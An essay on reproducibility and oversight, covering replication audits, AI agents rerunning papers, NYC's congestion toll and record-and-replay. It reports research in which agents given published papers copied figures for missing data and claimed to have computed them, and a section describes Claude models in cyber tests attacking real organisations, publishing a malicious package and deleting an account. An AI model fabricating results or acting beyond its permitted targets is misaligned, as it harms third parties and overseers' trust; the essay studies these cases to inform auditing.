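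Suppose a survey records employment as 1 for yes, 2 for no and 9 for "refused to answer". One researcher deletes the people coded 9, and another treats everyone who is not a 1 as unemployed. Both have followed the instruction to "control for employment", but they have analysed slightly different groups, and their coefficients will probably differ in the second decimal. If the original code contains the decision, a researcher who runs it unchanged will get the original number, but one who translates it into another programming language has to notice the decision and copy it.

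When Breznau and colleagues corrected for mistakes, only the teams with the code reliably succeeded. So even careful people could not consistently recover the numbers from a written description. A reported failure to reproduce a paper may also be the reproducer's fault, which is why an overseer should have a second person repeat the attempt before blaming the authors.

### AI agents that rerun papers

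Much of the work in these audits, such as installing packages, correcting file paths and finding the right table, is tedious rather than difficult. Researchers began handing this work to AI agents on a large scale in 2026.

In Xu and Yang's system, Anthropic's model Claude decides what to do next, but ordinary programs do all the statistics. It handles a paper as follows:

1. It reads the paper to find where the authors posted their materials, then downloads them.
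2. It repairs paths and other assumptions about the authors' computer, then runs all the code and records every regression the code produces.
3. A model that can read images extracts the coefficients from the paper's tables.
4. A program rounds each computed coefficient to the published number of decimals and looks for an exact match.
5. If too few coefficients match, the system tries to fix the problem, up to three times.

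Xu and Yang demonstrate their system on a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. The system ran 25 scripts and matched 31 of the 35 published coefficients. The other four needed a survey file that the authors could not share. The whole process, including some additional statistical tests, took less than four minutes. For papers with usable materials, the median time was under ten minutes, and the most complex paper took about an hour. Xu and colleagues had earlier spent about four years reanalysing 67 papers by hand. The new system processed those papers and 25 more within days, although it needed saved copies for 12 whose materials had disappeared from the internet.

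The system also reproduced the results of ten papers after fixing broken code, such as a script that used a column name missing from the data. Such repairs are useful but change the program, so an auditor should publish them with the result. In one paper that the system could not reproduce, the code ran properly but gave coefficients different from the published ones.

In the matching step, a coefficient may match a published number by chance if the project prints hundreds of coefficients and the paper reports only two decimals. Xu and Yang also compared only coefficients, so "fully reproducible" does not mean that a paper's standard errors or figures were reproduced.

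In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested AI coding agents. They first ran the code of 54 papers three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones exactly each time. This removed some results that depended on random numbers, such as a statistic that came out as 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41. They turned the stable results into questions with definite answers and added ten that nobody could answer because the data were missing, for a total of 221 questions.

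Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's Codex answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it could not handle a missing package or a fixed path, even though it had received extra instructions for such problems. With the same prompt as Claude Code, Codex scored 47.2%.

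An agent might also get the right number without running anything, by remembering the paper or copying from it, so Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files. On an older set of 28 social science papers, both agents scored 100% when the titles and authors were visible, but Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5% when the researchers removed this information.

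They then also gave the agents the published papers. In a further test, they also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the paper's.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all questions | Codex, all questions | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
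| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Giving agents the paper slightly raised their overall scores but made them less honest about missing data. For example, one study had a German and an American sample, but only the German data were public. When asked about the American sample, an agent should have answered that the data were missing. An agent with the paper could instead copy the published figure and claim to have computed it.

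Alizadeh and colleagues blame much of this on the instruction to match the paper. But for Claude Code, having the paper was enough, since it did no worse on the missing-data questions after the researchers added the instruction. The instruction seems to have mattered for Codex, whose correct answers fell from 27 to 18 out of 30. The sample is small (ten questions, each asked three times), but the problem is serious because a made-up success is worse for an overseer than an honest failure. An auditor can largely avoid it by hiding the published results from the agent that runs the code and using a separate program to compare the numbers afterwards.

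Agents can also try to reproduce a paper without its code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that the strongest models exactly matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced. This is not far below the 48.1% for human teams without code in Breznau's experiment, though the papers and scoring differed.

*PaperRepro* (2026), which describes another automated system, reports an average cost of $1.67 per paper with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. About a dollar of that was spent on running the code. Using a smaller model for that step cut the cost to $0.81, but the share of papers whose code ran fell from 72% to 48%. At these prices, a journal could afford to test every paper it accepts, though getting authors to share complete materials is still the harder problem.

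### Collecting new data

A replication with new data can test whether a result was due to chance, which rerunning the original calculation cannot do. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 20 times, gets 15 heads, and calculates a p-value of .04 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Anyone who reruns the calculation will get .04 again, but checking whether the coin is biased requires new tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided about once in every 24 sets of 20 tosses, so if researchers mostly publish lopsided results, many of the coins they report as biased will be fair.

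SCORE, a project that began in 2019, did the equivalent for social science. According to The New York Times (2026), it grew to include 865 researchers. They recruited new volunteers to repeat some of the experiments, and for studies based on government statistics they obtained and analysed their own data. Tyner and colleagues report the results for 274 claims of positive findings from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The replications gave a statistically significant result matching the original pattern for 151 claims, or 55.1%. When each paper was weighted equally, regardless of how many of its claims were tested, the rate was 49.3%.

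The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and 0.10 means 1%. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline. Studies are more likely to report a positive finding when chance inflates the effect, and that inflation doesn't carry over to the next sample.

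The 55% and Brodeur's 85% come from projects that covered different journals, years and kinds of study, so the gap between them doesn't show that 30% of findings are correctly calculated but false. A replication can also fail by chance or because people's behaviour has changed since the original study. And a finding can replicate even if the original code was lost and nobody can reproduce the original table.

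In Brodeur's project, 87% of significant results held up when teams added new data, such as a more recent round of a survey. Adding data is an easier test than starting again with an entirely new sample.

The commentary *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* objects to calling SCORE's rate low when nobody has specified an acceptable rate. The objection is fair for science as a whole, because a field that tests risky ideas should expect many of them to fail. It is less reassuring to someone who has to act on a single published claim and knows nothing else about it, because SCORE's result suggests that the claim has only about an even chance of replicating.

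### Reruns that repeat a mistake

Rerunning an analysis cannot reveal errors such as the large-scale duplication of observations that Brodeur's teams found in one of their worst cases. Suppose a study finds an effect 1.5 times as large as its standard error, which gives a p-value of about .13. If a mistake in combining two files then duplicates every row, the software counts the copies as new people. The effect stays the same, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The effect is now 2.1 times its standard error, the p-value is .03, and the authors publish a significant result.

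Anyone who runs their code on their data will get .03 again. Xu and Yang's system and Krähmer and colleagues would both count the coefficient as a match. In this example, the coefficient would match even if somebody had removed the duplicates, because only the standard error is wrong.

Other serious errors included a statistical model missing part of a required term, and code that used a different method from the one the article described. The teams could find both errors only by comparing the code with what the authors meant to do. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in 26% of the economics papers and 16% of the political science papers, though these errors did not always affect the conclusions.

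Sometimes the code and the numbers are both right, but the claim doesn't follow from them. Krähmer and colleagues describe an article whose authors claimed that one factor changed the effect of another without testing whether the change was statistically significant. A perfect rerun would reproduce every number in the article but wouldn't support the claim.

Rewriting the analysis in different software can catch such errors, but it can also produce disagreements that are hard to settle. One of Brodeur's teams used a different version of the authors' software and got noticeably different estimates, some of which changed in significance. Such a difference shows that the result depends on the software, but not which version is correct.

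Skilled people need far longer to read the code than the ten minutes an AI system needs to run it, and they can read only what the authors shared. About 30% of the papers in Brodeur's project came with the raw data and the code that cleaned them. For most of the others, the teams began with a file that the authors had already processed. If the rows were duplicated before the authors saved that file, the teams did not have the code that duplicated them.

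## Events and outcomes that happen only once

An auditor can repeat a published study's analysis, but not the election or new tax that the data describe. People can record these one-off events but not rerun them, because they cannot restore the starting conditions.

The introduction of New York City's congestion toll on 5 January 2025 is one such event. Most drivers now pay to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The toll for a car is $9 a day at peak times and $2.25 at other times. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%. To find out how much of that drop the toll caused, we would ideally rerun 2025 without it.

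### Three obstacles to a rerun

One obstacle is that nobody fully recorded the starting state. The MTA, the transit agency that runs the toll, counts vehicles entering the zone at 110 detection points, but Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, points out that these counts begin on the day the toll did. The agency's earlier baseline was 583,000 vehicles a day, but Streetsblog NYC (2025) notes that it included two highways the toll doesn't cover. An appendix to the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* reports unusually low counts at one site just before the toll and incomplete data at another.

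Prajapati tried to fill the gap with the city's older traffic counters, but only three street segments inside the zone had enough data from both before and after the toll. The estimate was a 42% fall in traffic, with a 95% confidence interval from a 76% fall to a 44% rise. When Prajapati pretended that the toll had started a year earlier, the estimated fall was even larger, though also very uncertain. The apparent drop may therefore partly reflect changes in which sensors were running, and more careful statistics can't replace the missing counts.

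The city could not return to its state on 4 January 2025, even with a perfect record of that day. If it switched the toll off today, some drivers would already have sold their cars, changed jobs or got used to the subway. Fuel prices and the number of people working from home would be different too.

Reintroducing the toll would also change the response researchers are trying to measure, because drivers who have already paid it for a year can't respond to it as a new charge. The original launch had a milder version of this problem. The city had planned to start the toll in June 2024, but the governor paused it. It received final approval that November, so drivers had weeks to adjust before it began. In Stockholm, drivers had already experienced the toll during a 2006 trial before it became permanent.

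Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without New York's congestion toll. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to match New York's traffic before the toll. An early version used data from Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. Cook and colleagues found that the toll raised speeds inside the toll zone by 11%.

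*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* criticises comparisons with other cities because they differ in density, public transport and the hours when people travel. Comparing Manhattan with other parts of New York avoids those differences, but the toll may have affected those areas too. The paper used two methods of choosing comparison areas, and total spending fell significantly under one but showed no significant effect under the other. Researchers can argue about which comparison is better, but they can't rerun the year to settle it.

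### Whether a single event can support knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in 1959 that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science" (quoted in Leonelli 2018, *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*). Popper thought scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. But a strange reading that one person reports and nobody can repeat may come from a faulty instrument, so it would be rash to give up a theory because of it.

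The general claim that charging drivers to enter a city centre reduces traffic meets Popper's standard fairly well. Singapore introduced such a charge in 1975, London in 2003, Stockholm in 2006 and Milan in 2008, and Prajapati's review found double-digit percentage reductions in traffic. If the next ten cities to introduce a charge saw no reduction, we would have good reason to doubt the claim. The claim that New York's toll caused the drop in traffic there in 2025 is also either true or false, but the standard doesn't help an official find out which, because nobody can repeat the year.

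Carol Cleland, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, defends research on single past events, arguing that the supposed superiority of experiments rests on flawed accounts of how science works, including Popper's. In a text on the teaching website SERC (2012), Cleland writes that geologists and other historical scientists propose several rival explanations for the traces they have found, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others. For example, a worldwide layer of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, supported the theory that an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs.

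We can often establish afterwards that a one-time event happened, because events tend to leave more traces than anyone needs to identify them. Cleland, in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination, a term from the philosopher David Lewis. A car trip into Manhattan may leave a photograph of the number plate, a charge on an account and a location history on the driver's phone. Any one of these is good evidence of the trip, even if the other two are lost. Predicting the trip a day earlier would have required knowing almost everything that could change the driver's mind.

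Ambulance records from New York provide a good test of Cleland's view. Ambulances became faster after the toll began, but around the same time the fire department ordered crews to take patients to the nearest hospital. Either change could explain the improvement. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing trips on either side of 60th Street, the edge of the toll zone. Because the order applied on both sides, only the toll should produce a sharp change at that line. Using about 1.6 million incidents, they found that the toll had cut total travel times by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%.

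Cleland's method works here because the toll has a sharp boundary. If the toll had covered the whole city, ambulance records might not have been enough to separate the two causes. The result is most reliable close to 60th Street and provides less evidence about the effect several miles away.

Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, argues that exact repetition suits only some kinds of research. Leonelli distinguishes six, mainly by how much control researchers have over the conditions and how far they rely on statistics:

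| Kind of research | Example | What researchers can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Computer engineering | The same results from the same data |
| Standardised experiments | Clinical trials | The same findings from a new run of the experiment |
| Partly standardised experiments | Experimental psychology | Agreement between different experiments, or differences that reveal a new source of variation |
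| Non-standard experiments and rare materials | Archaeology | Similar results from any skilled researcher with the same methods and materials |
| Case descriptions | Medical case reports | Similar patterns noticed by any skilled observer |
| Participant observation | Anthropology | Different accounts from different observers |

Research on the toll belongs in more than one row. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculations exactly, but the toll itself is closer to a medical case. For research that cannot be repeated, Leonelli recommends detailed documentation and triangulation (checking whether different kinds of evidence agree). In New York, plate readers recorded fewer vehicles, Google Maps data showed faster traffic, and ambulances took less time. A fault in the plate readers could not explain all three results, but some other change in 2025 that kept cars off the road might. The agreement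 is therefore better evidence that traffic eased than that the toll was responsible.

The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Leonelli quotes, accepts that most experiments are never replicated but thinks scientists should still treat replication as the ideal. Leonelli disagrees, partly because this ideal can encourage researchers to leave out local details. Researchers rarely report the food, bedding and lighting of laboratory mice, for instance, although these can change the results. Leonelli's emphasis on reporting local details seems more useful for one-off events, since nobody can go back for a missing detail. Claims about such events are still hard to check, because we can't send a second skilled observer to New York in January 2025 and so depend heavily on what people recorded at the time.

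### Replaying a program from a log

With computer programs, a sufficiently complete record can make a past run repeatable. Programmers often need this because some bugs appear once and then disappear when anyone looks for them. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, describe a tool called rr, which works as follows:

1. It draws a boundary around the program. Almost everything the processor does inside the boundary is deterministic.
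2. While the program runs, rr logs everything that comes in from outside, such as the contents of files, network messages and the time on the clock. It also logs the exact points at which the operating system interrupted the program.
3. To replay the run, rr executes the same instructions again. Whenever the program asks for something from outside, rr supplies the answer from the log.

A program might crash because it read the clock at one second to midnight. If a log recorded that reading, a programmer can replay the crash later, as many times as necessary, because the program will receive the old time from the log. The replay doesn't contact the outside world again, so replaying a payment doesn't send the money twice.

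On the most important programs tested, recording and replaying with rr took less than twice as long as a normal run. Programs that use several processor cores heavily slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time. rr also blocks direct access to the graphics processor, which could otherwise change the program's memory without leaving an entry in the log.

Replay is much less reliable if the log is incomplete. Mansur (2025), in *Can You Mimic Me?*, tested tools that record what a user does in an Android app and then repeat it. The tools could not reliably record and replay 17% of 34 ordinary tasks or 44% of 31 crashes. The timing between actions was a common cause of failure.

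Developers have adapted the method to AI agents by treating each response from the model as an outside input. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every response under a hash of the full request, and returns the stored response if the same request occurs during a replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists the conditions for replaying a group of agents exactly. The task, code and settings must stay the same, and the software around the models must be deterministic. The log must contain every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the replay must check that each request matches the log before using the stored response.

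### Where replay stops

A log contains answers only to the requests a program made. Suppose an AI agent offered a supplier $500 for a part and the supplier accepted. Replaying the log reproduces the deal. If a developer changes the offer to $400, the log contains no reply to it. The developer could ask the supplier now, but the supplier remembers the first deal and may answer differently than if the first offer had been $400. A second AI model could play the supplier, but its reply would be a guess.

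*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from the outside world. In a controlled replay, the tester supplies the tools' responses. A fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes new calls, so the tester also needs a rule for answering those.

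The same is true of the toll. A complete log of every trip in 2025 would show what drivers did when the toll was $9. It wouldn't show which trips they would have made at $15, or how much faster traffic would have moved for everyone else.

### Four incidents involving Claude models

Anthropic had to deal with this limit when it investigated what its Claude models had done during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a secret to find, and told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did have access. In four incidents, which involved seven test runs, models entered systems belonging to real organisations:

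- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside machines installed, and later entered a security company's database.
- An internal research model entered an unrelated organisation's system. It later stopped an attack when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
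- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system after trying and failing to end its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth in September and analysed the first three in more depth.

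Investigators could establish much of what happened from the transcripts, which contain the models' instructions, actions and written reasoning, and the replies they received. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website, and the version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times.

The models' beliefs were much harder to establish. Some of the models had repeatedly written that their targets were part of a simulation, and in July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed this. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

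One reason for the change was an experiment in which investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the replies from the transcript, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as real during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but this doesn't show whether it knew at the time that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic also used tools that interpret a model's internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubts, but it considers those results inconclusive.

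Anthropic could load the same models again, but it couldn't restore the internet to its earlier state, and a repeat on live systems could have harmed more people. Instead, it cut off a transcript at a chosen point and had the model continue from there many times, a method called resampling. If a continuation lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems.

The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but resampling showed that this may have been luck, which a single transcript could not show. When investigators restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It never stopped if they changed the details to make the company look fake, and it always stopped if they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

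Investigators also edited the other transcripts to test possible causes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of continuations from the original transcript, and in about 67% with added evidence that the business was real. The share fell to 23% with an added notice that access was forbidden, and to zero with a direct instruction to stay out. For this model, permission apparently mattered more than whether the target was real. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from 11% to 88%, but barely changed the model's actions.

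These experiments are evidence of how the models tend to behave, but they can't show what else would have happened in the real incidents. The outside replies were invented, and the earlier part of each transcript, which included the model's own actions, may have pushed the model to continue.

Anthropic also built a complete simulated version of the test. In it, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke harmful behaviour, so the 82% is not the probability of the original incident. For this reason, and because any model that decided its surroundings were simulated was right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

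### Rechecking a record

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of that run. It also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access. Reviews by METR and others can correct the analysis, but they don't rerun the incident.

Streetsblog NYC reported that an average of 538,955 vehicles a day entered central Manhattan in the toll's first working week, 8.17% below the baseline of 583,000. The correct figure is 7.6%, because the reported one divides the difference by the new count instead of the baseline. Anyone can find this mistake years later from the two counts. But rechecking the arithmetic can't remove the two untolled highways from the baseline or show how many people would have driven that week without the toll.

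The value of a recheck depends on how complete the record is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they included the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Numbering the entries in a log makes missing entries easier to notice, but it can't reveal events that nobody logged.

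Accurate time stamps let people work out the order of events and how long each lasted. Anthropic at first wrote that PyPI had removed a malicious package after about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. The correction affects estimates of how many machines could have installed the package. A time stamp from a separate organisation is stronger evidence because the record keeper can't easily backdate an entry.

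A record should also be tamper-evident, so that later changes are detectable. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 50, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 51. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, but the last one would then differ from any copy that somebody else had saved. Hashes can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

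Independent copies of data protect against loss and make changes to official figures easier to detect. In April 2026, the NYC Health Department revised its traffic figures for one expressway because of lane closures and missing data. It explained the revision, and anyone who had saved the earlier figures could see exactly what had changed. Researchers can also save copies of the MTA's vehicle counts, which the agency publishes.

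However, copies can't correct mistakes in the original. If the plate readers missed one motorcycle in ten, finding that error would require a separate count, such as one from video of the same street filmed at the time.

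## What oversight loses when a result cannot be re-executed

Suppose an AI company reports that its new model passed 398 of 400 safety tests. Outsiders who have the model and the tests can rerun the tests. Without both, they can read the company's logs, question its staff or send an inspector, but each is only a partial substitute for a rerun.

### What can replace a rerun

An overseer who reruns a result doesn't have to trust whoever produced it. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, people can believe a Lean proof by an AI model without trusting the model's reasoning, because they need to trust only the checker. If the producer keeps the materials secret, the nearest substitute for a rerun is a cryptographic proof of the computation.

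These proofs have recently become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token. The 2025 system that Karvonen and colleagues cited needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

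Provable inference still costs about 72 times as much per GPU as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The team also doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean version of the protocol and its running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. But they show only which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply is true or harmless.

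Another substitute is an inspector who sees the secret material and reports on it. Outsiders then have to trust the inspector, and the company may control what the inspector can publish.

A rerun is also open to people neither side chose, including those who become interested years later. If the materials can't be public, the producer can deposit them with a custodian that admits approved visitors. The weights of an AI model the size of Llama 4 Maverick would take up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so storage is cheap. Protecting the weights from theft is much harder. The custodian also decides who gets access, and a sceptic it turns away can't check anything.

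Reruns can settle disputes that would otherwise need a third opinion. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes an American and a Japanese group of mathematicians who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then resolved the dispute with another proof, which supported the Americans. The Japanese group went back to think again, although nobody had yet found the error.

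If both groups had written formal proofs, a checker would almost certainly have rejected one of them. But writing such proofs takes time. Bernstein spent a few weeks on computer-checked proofs for each of four papers, and estimated that two others would take a few months each because the proof libraries lacked the necessary background. That was in 2025, before AI models wrote formal proofs on the scale of the Riemann archive.

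When a result is wrong, a rerun can help find the first error, either by bisection or by pausing the program to inspect its state. The overseer can also check details that nobody thought to look at during the original run, such as the value of a variable at step 40,000. When an event can't be replayed, an expert has to reconstruct what happened from logs and witnesses. This takes time and skill, and the expert can't recover details that nobody recorded.

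Reruns also let people check old work with better tools, as Lean's users did when they rechecked Mathlib after the kernel repairs. When work can't be rerun, the best substitute is to keep the raw material as well as the conclusions. A hospital that freezes its patients' blood samples, instead of keeping only the test results, can later test them for a then unknown virus. The hospital has to pay for the freezers, protect its patients' privacy and accept that each new test uses up some of the sample.

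### Surprise audits

Overseers rarely have time to check every task, but a producer who can't predict which ones the overseers will rerun has a reason to do them all honestly. Cankaya uses the term "covert adversary" for someone who obeys the rules only when detection is likely.

Suppose an overseer reruns each task with a probability of 1%, and the producer has falsified 300 tasks. The chance of missing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the overseer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The general formula is

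P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − p × d)^k

where *p* is the share of tasks that the overseer audits, *d* is the chance that an audit of a falsified task detects the problem, and *k* is the number of falsified tasks. An exact check has a *d* of 1. If a looser check detects only 60% of the falsified tasks it examines, the result is 1 − 0.994^300, or about 84%. The overseer can get back to 95% by auditing 1.67% of tasks instead of 1%, which is two thirds more work.

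False alarms, which an exact check would not produce, are a bigger problem. If the looser check wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks, the chance of at least one false accusation in 100 audits of honest work is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the 300 falsified tasks are among 30,000, the overseer audits about 300 tasks, of which on average 3 are falsified and 297 are honest. The check correctly flags 1.8 tasks on average and wrongly flags almost 3, so more than 60% of its accusations are false.

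The overseer could choose to act only when a second, independent test also flags a task. This would cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 honest tasks, but also lower the chance of catching the producer from 84% to 66%.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they limit the penalties an overseer can fairly impose. With an exact check and a 1% audit rate, a producer who falsifies a single task has a 1% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain to deter someone who cares only about money. With the looser check, it must be about 167 times the gain, which is hard to justify if most accusations are false.

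These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The producer hands over final results before the overseer chooses which tasks to audit, and can't predict the choice.
- The overseer chooses each task independently. Choosing a fixed number at random would give almost the same answers.
- An exact check never misses a falsified task and never flags an honest one. In practice, an honest task can fail if the records are incomplete, and a rerun can't detect falsified inputs.
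- Each audit with the looser check has its own 60% chance of success and its own 1% chance of a false alarm.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. A check that works 60% of the time may always detect some ways of cheating and never detect others. Suppose the producer picks one method for all 300 tasks without knowing whether the check can detect it. The overseer's chance of success is then 60% of 95%, or 57%, instead of 84%. If the producer knows which methods the check misses, the chance is zero. False alarms can also share a cause. An honest company that uses an unusual type of GPU may trigger one in audit after audit, and retesting won't clear the company.

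Even with an exact check, random audits are a poor defence against a single act of sabotage. To have a 95% chance of catching one falsified task, the overseer has to rerun 95% of all tasks. The overseer would do better to check every task that could cause serious harm and sample the rest.

When nobody can rerun the work, an overseer can make surprise visits while it is happening. A food inspector can't repeat a restaurant's dinner service from last week but can arrive unannounced this week. Visits can also deter cheating, but they require trained staff on site and provide only indirect evidence about days without a visit.

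### Testing a model that may give another answer tomorrow

Rerunning a test of an AI model often gives a different score even if nobody has cheated. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and two runs will differ by 14 points or more about one time in 20. An overseer who gets 43 after a company reported 55 therefore has only weak evidence that the company exaggerated. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 points but takes ten times as much compute.

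Hardware can add to the variation, as Zhang and colleagues found when they changed only the number of GPUs. Recording the seed and the server's conditions can remove such differences, but then the rerun shows only that the company reported one run correctly, not how the model usually behaves.

An overseer needs fresh samples to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, ten runs have about a 60% chance of missing it, while 60 runs have only about a 5% chance. Repetition adds evidence because each run can turn out differently, unlike repeated runs of Lean's kernel on one file.

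The model may also have changed since the test. For example, Karvonen and colleagues explain that the weeks-long bug at Anthropic kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, which caused obvious syntax errors in code. Anyone who evaluated a model through the service during those weeks may have measured the bug as well as the model. Now that the bug is gone, an outsider can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

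As Pogorelec notes, an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves to customers. If the company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can reread saved transcripts, but they can't repeat earlier tests or ask the model new questions.

A company could reduce this loss by publishing a hash of the weights when evaluators test a model, keeping the weights after withdrawing the model, and letting evaluators test it again. FlashProve, or something like it, could then show that customers had been getting the model the evaluators tested. The company would also have to keep the old software working and store a record of the server's settings.

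### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, secrecy limited outside checks of a major study by the evaluation nonprofit METR of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included figures on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

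METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

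Outsiders can check part of this with public scores, but the unreleased models matter a great deal. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores rule out that interpretation.

METR also had better evidence than the benchmark index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether this affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but can't judge it.

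A second look at this evidence would be especially useful because METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reviewer could reach different conclusions. So far, only METR and Anthropic have seen it.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the figure was to the threshold.

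METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without an outside reviewer, the public would not have known about this doubt. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says Anthropic's February report had also relied substantially on private evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey.

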